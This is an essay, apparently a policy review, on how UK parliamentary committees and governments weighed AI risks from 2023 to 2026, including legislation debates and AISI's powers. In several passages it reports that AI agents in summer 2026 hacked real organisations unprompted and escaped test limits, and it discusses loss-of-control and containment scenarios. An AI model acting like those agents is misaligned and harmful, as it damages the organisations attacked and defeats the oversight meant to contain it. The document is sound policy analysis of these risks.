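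Defenders of the calculation can reply that even a small reduction in risk would be worthwhile. A programme that lowered the chance of seven billion deaths by one in 10 million would save 700 lives on average. But nobody could check whether a programme had done so. The objections are therefore strong against using expected death tolls to rank risks, but much weaker against paying researchers to narrow down the probability of extinction, since the value of every other policy on extinction depends on that probability.

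### Comparing the judgements with events

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's judgements cover the three years to February 2027. By early December 2026, 34 months into that period, there were no reports of an AI-related event killing more than 1,000 people in Britain, costing the country tens of billions of pounds, or threatening human life worldwide.

The "minor to moderate" rating for near-term risks is harder to check because nobody keeps a reliable count of the deaths and losses that LLMs cause. The November 2026 attack on the Department for Work and Pensions shows the difficulty. If investigators confirm that the attackers used AI and the cost exceeds £1 billion, the attack will have been worse than the committee's near-term range but still far short of a catastrophe. If they find no sign of AI, it will not count as an AI harm.

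The committee's forecasts about capability are easier to judge, and several were good. It expected models to become more capable and connect to more tools and thought some improvement in complex tasks and error correction was highly likely. It also expected open models to remain behind the best closed ones, which is consistent with AISI's July 2026 estimate for hacking.

In its report of early 2024, the Lords committee did not say how fast models would improve. According to the AI Security Institute, models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks just over 10 per cent of the time when the report came out, and 50 per cent of the time by late 2025. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete hacking tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience.

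The government had judged in 2023 that generative AI was unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025, and the committee repeated this in a footnote. The forecast held, because an AI system that fails half of the apprentice-level tasks has not automated the whole job. But it would have been a poor guide to the following summer, when agents were breaking into real organisations without anyone telling them to.

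In 2024, the year of the Lords report, models also passed the AI Security Institute's expert baseline in biology, a score of 38 per cent set by people with doctorates or equivalent experience. The institute cautioned that knowledge alone is far from sufficient.

Other forecasts were too vague to be proved wrong. The committee wrote that some automation of model development "may occur" and might speed the work up significantly. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this was right and important. But "may" is compatible with any outcome, which is why the UK government, in its guidance on uncertainty, warns intelligence analysts against words such as "might". The committee's "realistic possibility" of game-changing leaps is vague in a different way, because the committee never defined a leap. Readers could therefore disagree about whether the jump in hacking ability that AISI measured in April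 2026 counts as one.

The clearest omission is a near-term worst case that nobody intends. The committee listed malfunction and loss of control among the general ways risks might arise, but its worst cases for the four near-term risks all involve people who mean to do harm. The agent incidents of summer 2026 did not fit that pattern, although the damage was too small to contradict the committee's view of severity.

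### Why a quiet three years proves little

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the committee judged the risk correctly. Two forecasters in February 2024 might have put the chance of a catastrophe within three years at 2 per cent and 20 per cent. A reader with no reason to prefer either forecast would start by giving each an even chance of being right.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe within three years at 2 per cent, another puts it at 20 per cent, and a reader initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. If three years pass without a catastrophe, the reader's confidence in the first forecaster should rise from 50 per cent to 98 ÷ (98 + 80), or about 55 per cent. If a catastrophe happens, it should fall to 2 ÷ (2 + 20), or about 9 per cent.

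Three years without a catastrophe cannot show what the committee meant by "not likely", because that was the more probable result even if the committee meant a 35 per cent chance of one. Forecasts about existential risk are even harder to test against outcomes, because nobody would be left to record that a forecast of survival had been wrong.

Researchers can test forecasters properly only by collecting many predictions about events that clearly happen or don't. If someone calls 100 events "highly likely", 80 to 90 of them should occur. Tetlock and Karger (2025) take this approach in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, collecting monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time.

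The median expert also gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November 2026. This early success does not prove the 60 per cent forecast wrong, just as three years without a catastrophe would not prove "not likely" right. Comparing hundreds of such forecasts with outcomes would show whether the experts regularly expected progress too late.

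No panel can build a track record of forecasting extinction, so a committee that wants to update its judgement has to examine the conditions behind it. The peers said their view of catastrophic risk might change as more became known about next-generation models and as open models spread, and both have now happened. They made their forecast when GPT-4 was the best public model, so a committee that repeated their wording in February 2027 would be making a new forecast, about agents that can work for days without help. Since the peers' report, the AI Security Institute has said it is "plausible" that the present trend will lead to human-level AI in the coming years, using another term that is not on the probability yardstick. The peers' judgement about existential risk within a decade runs until February 2034.

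## How the committees weighed present harms against existential risk

After judging how likely a disaster is, a committee must still advise ministers how much time and money to spend on it, given that fraud, biased software and copyright also need attention. The Science Committee and the Lords committee both put present harms first, for different reasons, but neither told ministers to ignore the larger dangers.

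### The twelve challenges

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee organised its August 2023 interim report around twelve challenges. It returned to all twelve in its final report, published in May 2024, and suggested how to address each.

| | Challenge | The problem in August 2023 | The suggestion in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bias | AI can treat groups of people unfairly | Independent tests before use, and published figures on bias |
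| 2 | Privacy | AI can identify people and use their data in ways the public does not want | Detailed guidance from regulators, with penalties |
| 3 | Misrepresentation | People can fake someone's words or behaviour | A new offence for sexual deepfakes, and action against slow platforms |
| 4 | Access to data | Few organisations hold very large datasets | Competition enforcement and a national data bank |
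| 5 | Access to compute | Few organisations have enough computing power | Wider access for researchers and smaller firms |
| 6 | Black box | Some models cannot explain their results | Accept this, and check the results instead |
| 7 | Open source | Open code may help innovation, while closed code may be easier to regulate | Aim for a competitive market instead of choosing a side |
| 8 | Copyright | Developers use other people's work | A licensing scheme |
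| 9 | Liability | Nobody has settled who answers for harm | Official guidance, and new law where necessary |
| 10 | Employment | AI will disrupt jobs | Education and retraining |
| 11 | International coordination | Countries are regulating a global technology separately | Cooperation, but no global regime |
| 12 | Existential | Some people think AI threatens human life | Leave it mainly to the national security services and AISI |

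The existential challenge's twelfth place on the list doesn't show how important the members thought it was. They did not call the list a ranking, and the order would be strange for one, with access to data ahead of copyright and copyright ahead of jobs. The summary of the final report calls the black box challenge, which is sixth, perhaps the most far-reaching of all. Neighbouring items tend to share a subject, and the existential challenge follows international coordination because the members saw it as a "related but separate" question about international security.

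The committee asked the government to explain how it would address every item, and wanted the list to be the basis for discussion at the Bletchley summit. The members avoided the difficult choice of which items to put first, so a minister who could do only half the work would not have known from the list where to start.

In the twelfth challenge, the members wrote that if a major threat to human life was a possibility, "governance needs to provide protections for national security". Since very little is impossible, they were in effect asking for protection whatever the odds. National security is an awkward fit for the whole problem, though. Security services look for hostile states, terrorists and criminals, and they might well spot someone trying to make a weapon with a chatbot's help. In Cohen's scenario, a developer loses control of its own system, and there is no such enemy to find.

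The twelfth challenge also seems inconsistent with the members' warning, earlier in the report, against imagining sentient machines "capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". If the warning applied to AI in general, it would leave little basis for the existential challenge, because both abilities are central to the usual argument about loss of control. The word "sentient" made these abilities sound more fantastic than they are, since software does not need feelings to rewrite code. Researchers had also been pursuing self-improvement for 67 years by the time of the report. Two pages before the warning, the members had quoted the plan for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, whose organisers hoped to find out how to make machines "improve themselves".

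The prime minister warned the Liaison Committee that AI could soon improve itself "without human direction" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). The Science Committee had also changed its tone by then. Its new chair wrote to the minister for AI in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had "escaped the test limits".

### Existential risk in the Science Committee's final report

In May 2024 the committee kept existential risk as the twelfth challenge on its list but played down the urgency. It wrote that existential risk "may not be an immediate concern but it should not be ignored". It said regulators should concentrate on what AI was already doing, while the security services, supported by AISI, assessed and responded to existential risk. It thought the government's 2023 description of the risk as "high impact but low probability" appeared to be accurate.

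They gave little evidence for agreeing. On the same pages they quoted an international scientific report, published 11 days earlier, which found no consensus among experts about how likely the worst outcomes were or when they might happen. This lack of consensus is a reason to distrust any estimate, including a low one.

The members also quoted the government's two descriptions of how people might lose control of AI. In one, AI systems seek more influence. In the other, people hand over more and more important decisions until taking them back is hard. The security services are badly placed to notice this gradual loss of control, because it would happen in banks, hospitals and government offices. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and other financial firms, had already told the committee that because AI could make decisions by itself, it was unclear who was responsible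 for them. So the ordinary regulators, whom the committee wanted to focus on present harms, might see the early stages first.

The plan also relied on AISI, and the members were concerned about reports that AISI could not get access to unreleased models. They did not say who would decide that the danger had grown, or how. If someone decided it had, governments were to discuss it at international gatherings such as the AI summits. The plan for a growing existential risk went no further than these talks because the members had doubted, under the eleventh challenge, that a global regime was either realistic or desirable.

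### The Lords committee's call for a rebalance

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was blunter. It wrote in the summary of its February 2024 report that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety", and that concerns about existential risk were exaggerated. In the milder chapter on risk, the peers hoped that such concerns would decline as people understood the technology better, and accepted that the government had a duty to monitor every possibility.

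The word "pivoted" came from a witness, Dame Wendy Hall. She thought safety was important but told the peers that ministers had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks", while work on skills, adoption by industry and help for disrupted sectors was slipping. The peers supported her view with a timeline. In March 2023 ministers announced a taskforce to build up Britain's capabilities in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular tasks. In April they gave it £100 million and asked it to encourage the use of safe models. By September they had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to reflect its role in evaluating risk. In November it became AISI, while the work on using AI in public services stayed in the department. Ministers also closed the AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body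 that looked for ways to maximise the benefits of data and AI.

The peers argued for a rebalance partly on safety grounds. Moez Draief of the AI company Mozilla.ai told them that people often learn the skills needed for safety work by building commercial models. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that Britain would probably lose influence over international standards if it failed to become a centre for LLMs. Both points are plausible, though the Bletchley summit, which the committee praised, had brought Britain a good deal of influence without a leading British LLM.

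Tech Monitor reported that the committee's criticism surprised industry observers, who regarded the Conservative government as hands-off. The committee and the observers could both be right, because ministers had talked a lot about frontier safety without proposing a law on it.

The peers supported continued work on catastrophic risk. They asked AISI to publish its assessment of the routes to catastrophe as an immediate priority, wanted compulsory tests for the riskiest models, and thought it naïve to rely on voluntary promises from a few companies. They could hold these views and still call existential concerns exaggerated because a catastrophe, as the committee defined it, need not involve any loss of control. Their complaint about safety was also about proportion, as they wrote that a focus on high-stakes safety would not be enough "on its own".

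The positions are harder to combine in practice. The committee's scenario of destructive cyber tools included software that improves itself and, to some degree, copies itself. Both abilities would also help an AI system escape control, so a researcher who studied for AISI how such tools could lead to catastrophe would be studying existential risk for much of the work.

Besides the work on open models, the committee wanted AISI to find ways to encourage designs that are safe from the start, and to develop methods for identifying and reducing social harms such as bias. AISI could hardly do all this if the government lost interest in it, so the peers probably wanted AISI to do a broader job and ministers to talk less about existential risk. They asked the government to "recalibrate its political rhetoric and attention", and to appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers to AISI.

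### The distraction argument

The call for a rebalance rested on a common argument that talk of extinction distracts people from more useful work. Both committees reported this argument without testing it. The Lords committee attributed it to "several stakeholders" and cited the Clifford Chance technology lawyer Arnav Joshi, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the company Kairoi. The Science Committee had quoted Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, who said that a focus on artificial general intelligence "takes the oxygen out of the room".

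The argument starts from limited attention. Time ministers spend on superintelligence leaves them less time for problems such as biased recruitment software, and Parliament has a limited number of days for new laws.

Critics add that alarm about existential risk may help the largest companies gain influence and favourable rules. The Open Data Institute, a nonprofit that promotes the responsible use of data, told the peers that the agenda for the Bletchley summit reflected a narrow view of risk, shaped largely by big technology firms. Meta is awkwardly placed to make this argument, since it is one of those firms and had its own reasons for playing down the danger.

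Critics also worry that speculation displaces evidence, because frightening stories are easier to remember than error rates. The Science Committee quoted Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at *MIT Technology Review*, who suggested that if something sounds like bad science fiction, "maybe it is".

People who argue that existential risk is a distraction can disagree about what ministers should do instead. Some think ministers are neglecting people whom AI already harms, and usually want more rules, while others think the economy is being neglected, and many of them want fewer. The Lords committee made both complaints in one sentence, warning that existential risk must not distract the government from opportunities or from more limited immediate risks. But the two aims would compete for any money saved on existential risk, and strict rules on biased software might hold back some of the companies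 that the peers wanted to help.

One reply is that much of the same work addresses both present harms and existential risk. Inspectors with a right to examine a model before release could check whether it helps people make pathogens and whether it gives worse answers to some groups than to others. A duty to report serious incidents could cover an agent that breaks out of a test and a diagnostic tool that misses cancers. The strings of meaningless text that Russell described could get a chatbot to produce either weapons advice or racist abuse, so fixing this weakness would reduce both dangers. Sam Cannicott, an official at DSIT, told the peers that AISI would look at harms to society and involve professional ethicists.

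The overlap has limits, because tests of frontier models would miss simpler systems such as the police's face-matching software.

Another reply is that nobody could learn from an extinction. A regulator can often wait for evidence of bias and then order a company to correct it, which is too late for the first victims but protects later ones. The House of Lords Library quotes the head of MI5, who said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" but thought it "reckless to ignore the potential" for AI to cause harm. This is a sound argument for acting before there is proof, but it does not show how much to do, and it would apply equally to any imaginable disaster that nobody could survive.

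### Whether safety crowded out other work

Events in 2023 give the distraction argument some support. Two advisory bodies with broad remits closed while AISI grew, and Hall, who knew the field well, thought that other work was suffering. Camrose told the peers that the government had closed the bodies to become more agile and was still interested in responsible innovation. The timing fits Hall's account, but it does not show that the focus on safety caused the closures.

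AISI was to have about £400 million by the end of the decade. In the same year, ministers announced £900 million and then another £500 million for computing, three and a half times as much in total, mainly to help researchers and businesses. On these figures, spending on safety was not leaving the pursuit of opportunity short of money. When the Starmer government later cancelled one of the main projects, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, peers expected ministers to blame a shortfall in the public finances.

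AISI did not take much of the money available for skilled people either, at least at first. Its budget for 2023–24 was £35.5 million, but 86.6 per cent of this was for capital spending such as equipment, leaving about £4.8 million for running costs, including salaries.

The comparison looks worse for work on bias. McLean told the peers that the government's activity had remained balanced though its public language had changed, and the committee listed several programmes that supported her claim. The one aimed at unfair AI was a £400,000 competition. AISI's £100 million for its first two years was 250 times as much. That ratio exaggerates the gap, because the police, the data protection regulator and others deal with AI harms from their own budgets. It still makes the complaint about neglected harms more credible than the one about neglected business.

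Parliament worked on a present harm while ministers' interest in frontier safety was at its height. The Science Committee recorded in its final report that MPs amended the Criminal Justice Bill on 15 May 2024 to create an offence of making sexually explicit deepfakes without consent. The offence was then at risk because the coming election might leave no time to pass the bill.

By 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, the committee most concerned with present harms, saw economic growth as the main competitor for ministers' attention. It wrote that the government had concentrated on the growth AI could bring, while taking important steps against some risks, particularly in national security. A supporter of the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms could reply that national security was the one kind of risk for which the committee gave ministers particular credit.

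Budgets and bills are only rough signs of attention. A better test would measure how officials or voters rank present harms before and after they hear warnings about extinction, and compare any change with that in a similar group that hears no warning.

### How ministers answered the charge

Before the Lords committee reported, the government's witnesses gave it different answers about the balance between safety and innovation. Hogarth defended the emphasis on safety, saying that national security was urgent and that the government should deal with it before it could "really start to think about the opportunities". McLean thought there was no imbalance in the work. Camrose admitted an imbalance in the tone and hoped to give safety and innovation equal emphasis in future.

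After the report, ministers adopted McLean's answer. In their formal response of 2 May 2024, they pointed to their spending on both computing and AISI. Stowell wrote back the same day, and Donelan (2024) replied on 16 May that she hoped the committee was now assured of "a balanced strategic approach". She also welcomed the committee's recognition of the government's focus on balance, although the committee had found three months earlier that the government was not striking the right balance.

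Donelan's evidence was a list of commercial and research programmes, many of them less than a year old, and more than £100 million for AI innovation and regulation. But she wrote first about the Bletchley summit and a new agreement between AISI and its American counterpart, which suggests the government was proudest of these. The rest of the letter mainly answers Stowell's questions about copyright, competition and research funding. The letter has no section on fraud, abuse imagery or bias, so it did little to answer the half of the charge about near-term risk. The claim of being "balanced" is also hard to test unless a minister says what share of money or staff would count as unbalanced.

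### The Lords debate of November 2024

The committee's members did not all agree, as Parallel Parliament's transcript of the debate on 21 November 2024 shows. Stowell, who opened the debate, wanted better early warning of catastrophes but thought the greatest danger was missing the opportunity. She told the House, "we cannot afford to let fear dominate the conversation", and cited an estimate that France had spent €7.2 billion on AI since 2018, 60 per cent more than Britain. Baroness Wheatcroft, another member of the committee, warned against a "climate of fear".

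Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who had not served on the inquiry, was more afraid of people losing control of the technology than of its misuse. He had asked Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about the danger, whether there was any good news. Hinton replied, "It's a good time to be 76". Strasburger also quoted Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who has compared spending on unlikely disasters to insuring a house against fire. The comparison explains why a small chance of disaster can justify spending, but it is less useful for deciding how much to spend, because insurers can base premiums on known rates of house fires.

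Strasburger complained that the peers had given existential risk seven of their report's 259 paragraphs. His count was correct, but they gave another 13 to catastrophic risk, close to the 16 on near-term security. He was less fair about their forecast, telling the House that they had ruled out existential disaster for only three years and leaving out their view that it was highly unlikely within ten. He had a stronger objection to their *hope* that concern would fade, which is no substitute for a policy.

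Lord Griffiths, a Labour member of the committee, sided with Strasburger. He recalled disagreeing when Wooldridge, the specialist adviser, urged members at the outset to concentrate on the positive. The report's optimism may therefore reflect its adviser's encouragement as well as the evidence. Griffiths had known Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany was no longer trying to build an atomic bomb. He concluded from Rotblat's example that the public needs to hear from people inside the "engine room" of a dangerous technology, and two years later the Business Committee took evidence from such people.

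Lord Knight, also Labour, agreed with the committee that attention had shifted too far towards a narrow view of safety, and he wanted a more positive vision for AI. But he also said that AI could pose a risk of extinction and needed guard rails like those in medicine and defence. The division did not follow party lines. Even Camrose, now in opposition, called the warnings from Strasburger and Griffiths a "very good" corrective.

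Patrick Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser and by then a Labour minister, replied for the government that experts hotly debated the existential threat. He cited Yann LeCun of Meta, who thought it "preposterously ridiculous", Hinton, who wanted the world to confront it, and Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted a middle way. Vallance called Hassabis's view balanced, but being in the middle does not make it more likely to be right.

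Strasburger had asked what ministers were doing to reduce the particular risk of losing control. Vallance answered that a central team of officials and AI experts was monitoring AI risks and would, in the long term, have to consider whether and when "autonomous harm" might emerge. He also promised binding requirements for the few companies developing the most advanced models. Ministers could learn of a danger through monitoring but not reduce it that way, so his answer depended mainly on the binding requirements, and the government had yet to introduce the law that would impose them.

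### Two reports in autumn 2026

Two committees reported on AI within ten weeks of each other in 2026, and they emphasised different dangers. The report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published on 14 September, concentrated on the rights to equal treatment, privacy, and an effective remedy for people who suffer harm. It described the law as patchy and confused, with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. It also objected that powerful developers could pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often know less about the risks and have less money to deal with them.

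The Joint Committee on Human Rights did consider existential risk. It took evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has written a book on superintelligence, and introduced him by citing Stephen Hawking's warning that AI might redesign itself and supersede humanity. However, the summary of the committee's report does not mention extinction or loss of control, though both subjects were within its remit because human rights law also protects the right to life. The committee finished taking evidence before some of the year's most prominent events and said it might return to the subject.

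The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported on 18 November, after the summer's agent incidents. It listed loss of control, along with misuse and cyberattacks, among the risks that might outpace people's ability to understand and limit them. One of the ten gaps it identified concerns what companies do with a model before release, including how they train it, use it internally and contain it (keep it inside the systems where it is supposed to operate). The incidents had shown why containment matters, since agents had broken out of tests. Another gap is the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model's use. The Science Committee's twelve challenges had included neither of these gaps.

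Yet the Business Committee presented its report as a plan for growth. It cited estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over a decade. At the top of that range, the economy would be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The committee argued for safety rules because it thought people would need to trust AI before they adopted it. The Lords committee had told ministers in 2024 to shift their attention from safety towards opportunity, but the Business Committee told them that the opportunity depended on more safety. When the committee opened its inquiry, Byrne had said that AI had great potential for good, but that companies could not be free "to unleash dangers they cannot control".

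That argument works better for some dangers than others. A series of frightening incidents may well put customers off, but a danger that stays hidden until it is too late would not reduce trust beforehand, so a government that cared only about adoption would have little reason to look for it.

The two 2026 reports overlap on redress. The Business Committee included liability among the gaps it identified and gave digital rights a short chapter. A worker marked for dismissal by a faulty system and a company hacked by an escaped agent both need to know whom they can sue. Preventing the harm would require rules on how employers use AI in the first case and controls on frontier models in the second.

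## Calls for legislation and the governments' replies

Ministers can pay for research into AI risks without a new law, but they need one to make a company hand over a model for testing or delay its release. Committees have asked for laws on AI since 2023. Sunak's government declined to legislate, Starmer's government promised a bill but never introduced it, and Burnham's has so far preferred to seek an international agreement.

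| Report | Request | Government reply | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science Committee, 31 August 2023 | A "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech | 16 November 2023: no bill for now | No bill |
| Lords committee, 2 February 2024 | Compulsory tests for high-risk models | 2 May 2024: testing stays voluntary | Testing still voluntary |
| Science Committee, 28 May 2024 | Readiness to legislate if voluntary promises fail | 10 January 2025: legislation needed, consultation to follow | No bill |
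| Business Committee, 18 November 2026 | Action on ten gaps, including new legal powers | Due by 18 January 2027 | No formal reply yet |

All three replies missed the two-month deadline. The January 2025 reply took more than seven months, partly because of the general election, after which the Commons had to appoint a new committee to receive it.

### The Sunak government's case for waiting

The monarch reads out the government's planned laws in the King's Speech at the start of each session of Parliament. In August 2023 the Science Committee wanted an AI bill in the next speech, that November, because an election was due by January 2025. A bill left out of the speech would probably have to wait for the next Parliament. The members feared that it might then not become law until late 2025, and no such bill had become law by that time.

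The committee's first request was mainly for a law that would bind regulators rather than developers. Its example was a legal duty on existing regulators to have due regard to the white paper's five principles. Ofcom, for instance, would have had to consider fairness and transparency when it dealt with AI, but OpenAI would not have had to show anyone a model before releasing it.

Sunak answered the call for legislation before the government's formal reply came out. In a speech in late October, he asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand, and the King's Speech of 7 November contained no general AI bill. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's response on 16 November.

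Sunak had a good argument against detailed rules, because safety tests written into law for the chatbots of 2023 would have been of little use for the agents of 2026. His argument is weaker against a law that gives officials a right to information. Camrose told peers that the evidence to justify a law on frontier AI did not exist anywhere, but much of the evidence that did exist was inside the companies. A right to examine their models would have helped the government find out whether it needed stricter rules.

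In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for compulsory tests for high-risk, high-impact models. It said that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms was naïve. A company that had made no commitment could release a dangerous model without warning, and ministers would have no power to respond.

Four days after the Lords report, the government published its conclusions from the white paper consultation. It accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate, once people understood the risks better, and said it might place binding requirements on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. By the time ministers replied to the peers in May, the two sides disagreed mainly about when to legislate.

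Officials had no agreed warning indicators for judging when understanding had matured. Waiting was also risky because a bill often takes a year to pass. Hacking ability was growing so fast, as AISI later found, that if a government started drafting only after a model alarmed it, models would be far more capable by the time it gained its powers.

In May 2024 the Science Committee asked for less than it had the previous summer. It wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if existing regulators and voluntary promises proved inadequate, and to report regularly to Parliament on whether they had. It also thought the regulators were underfunded relative to the companies they dealt with. In the committee's press notice, reproduced by Wired-Gov, Greg Clark called on the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release.

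Even without legislation, ministers could have named companies that withheld models from testing. This might have worked on a company that sold to banks and hospitals, since those customers care about safety. But AISI depended on the companies' goodwill, so it had a reason not to embarrass one that had let it test some models but withheld others. Naming would also have done nothing about a company that submitted its model, was told it was dangerous and released it anyway.

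### What became of Labour's bill

Labour had promised a law before the Science Committee finished its inquiry. Two days after the Lords report, Peter Kyle, then shadow technology secretary, told the BBC that a Labour government would replace the voluntary agreement on testing with a statutory code. The party's June 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but it did not list a bill for this.

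That November Kyle said he would make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding and give AISI independence from ministers. On 10 January 2025 the Science Committee published the government's response to its final report. Ministers agreed that legislation was needed and promised to consult on it. This went further than the committee, which had asked only that the government be ready to legislate.

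Three days after the response, Starmer launched a plan to expand computing power and spread the use of AI. At a summit in Paris in February, Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration on AI that about 60 other countries supported. Later that month, the press reported that ministers had postponed the bill to stay close to Donald Trump's administration, which opposed new restrictions on AI companies. Kyle then considered a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. He left the department in September 2025 without opening the consultation on frontier AI.

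The reports about Trump relied on unnamed Labour sources, so they are not conclusive, though the timing fits. Starmer also had his own reasons to hesitate, since he had repeatedly said, as Ball noted, that he expected economic growth to depend partly on AI. Adding copyright to the bill would have brought musicians, publishers and newspapers into a negotiation that had mainly concerned a few AI companies. While those companies kept letting AISI test at least some of their models, ministers could delay the bill without any obvious consequence.

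MPs and peers continued to call for legislation. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) includes a debate on AI safety in which Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, said that inspectors could audit a regulated service provided by people, but that there was no equivalent way to enforce the rules when an AI tool provided the same service. He said that both the rules and their enforcement needed to cover automated tools.

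In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a peer attributed ministers' "regulatory squeamishness" partly to AI being developed by private companies rather than governments. The peer said that the United States feared falling behind China, while Britain feared harming growth and pointed to Europe as a warning. The peer added that the government was legislating on cybersecurity across many sectors but had hesitated to do the same for AI safety, even though the Pope, the Archbishop of Canterbury, the head of MI5 and the founders of Anthropic were all calling for action.

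AISI did not get a statutory footing either, and it has no legal right to see a model. If an Act of Parliament had set up AISI and defined its powers, ministers would normally have needed another Act to abolish it or change its purpose. Instead, the Starmer government renamed it in 2025 and Burnham moved it to the Cabinet Office in 2026, both by administrative decision. A future prime minister could close it in the same way.

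### Burnham's ministers and the cyber bill

After the agent incidents of summer 2026, Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government was considering new legal requirements for AI companies. In his September statement to the Commons, Narayan announced no frontier AI bill. He listed £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a government team that could respond to agent incidents. He also mentioned £210 million for the cybersecurity of public services, £90 million for the wider economy, and new guidance.

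Narayan said he would consider strengthening protections through the Cyber Assessment Framework, which public bodies and essential services use to check their defences, or through a planned statutory code. These are mainly rules for organisations that an agent might attack, and they would do little to make an AI company keep its agents under control. The organisations affected that summer had already met cybersecurity standards, which was a good reason to look at developers' duties as well.

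Byrne wrote to Narayan about AI regulation nine days later. In his reply of 23 September, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without promising a law or ruling one out.

Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, the day before the Business Committee's first hearing. He said that Parliament's laws to protect children in the early textile mills had achieved little because nobody could enforce them, so in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued from this that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and he described AISI, with more than a hundred technical experts, as one of them.

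The story supports the committees at least as well. Factory laws before 1833 had no inspectors, but the inspectors of 1833 could enter a mill without the owner's consent. AISI's experts are inspectors of a kind for frontier AI, but they have no such right, and Britain has no frontier AI law.

The government did seek some powers that autumn. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced measures on the day of the speech. A week later, ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens cybersecurity rules for essential services such as energy and health. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers were to settle the details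 in later regulations, after consulting the industry.

In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticised the amendment and argued that it went much further. She wrote that if an energy company used an AI model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests, and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith also complained that Parliament would have only one real opportunity to examine the clause.

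Both accounts may be accurate, because ministers can take a broad power and say they intend to use it narrowly. On Smith's reading, this was the closest any of the three governments had come to binding frontier developers. The power could be useful in the Lords committee's infrastructure scenario, in which a model fails while connected to an electricity or water system. But it would apply only if an essential service used the model, so it might not cover a chatbot that could help someone make a biological weapon but that no essential service used. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said it would compare the bill's new protections with the evidence from its inquiry, including on how companies test models and report incidents.

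### The superintelligence bill

On 8 September, Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reported that MPs and peers from several parties wrote to Prime Minister Burnham three days later to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement.

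The government said the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills rarely pass unless the government finds time for them, so its opposition made the ban very unlikely to become law, even if the bill passed its second reading (the first full debate), scheduled for 13 November.

Narayan argued at the Labour Party conference that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, a claim Breese (2026) examined in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Narayan said Britain did not have the energy or data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier LLM in the country. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

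John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on copyrighted work without permission can be sued by the owner, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. The developer can pay for licences and carry on, or train the model abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of its image generator, but by the time of the trial it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain, and dropped that part of the case.

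Narayan's point about data centres concerns what Britain can build today, and more investment could change that. It also addresses only part of Sobel's bill, which covered the deployment and operation of superintelligence as well as its development. The bill would therefore have applied to a British company using a system built in California, and neither copyright nor a shortage of electricity would prevent such use.

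Other objections to the bill were stronger. People still disagree about what superintelligence is, as a minister had told the Lords in January, and a court could not enforce a ban without a workable definition. If the definition required a system to be better than people at everything, a developer might discover only after building one that it had broken the law. If the definition covered any system better than experts at some important task, the law might ban software that doctors already used. A British ban would also do little about a loss of control that began in another country, so the signatories wanted a treaty too.

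### The Business Committee's ten gaps

In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance, and identified ten gaps. Its proposals don't depend on a definition of superintelligence. The right-hand column of the table gives examples of what closing each gap might involve.

| | Gap | What closing it might involve |
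|---|---|---|
| 1 | No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | The government decides in advance which results are too dangerous |
| 2 | No statutory powers for model access | A company must let officials test a model |
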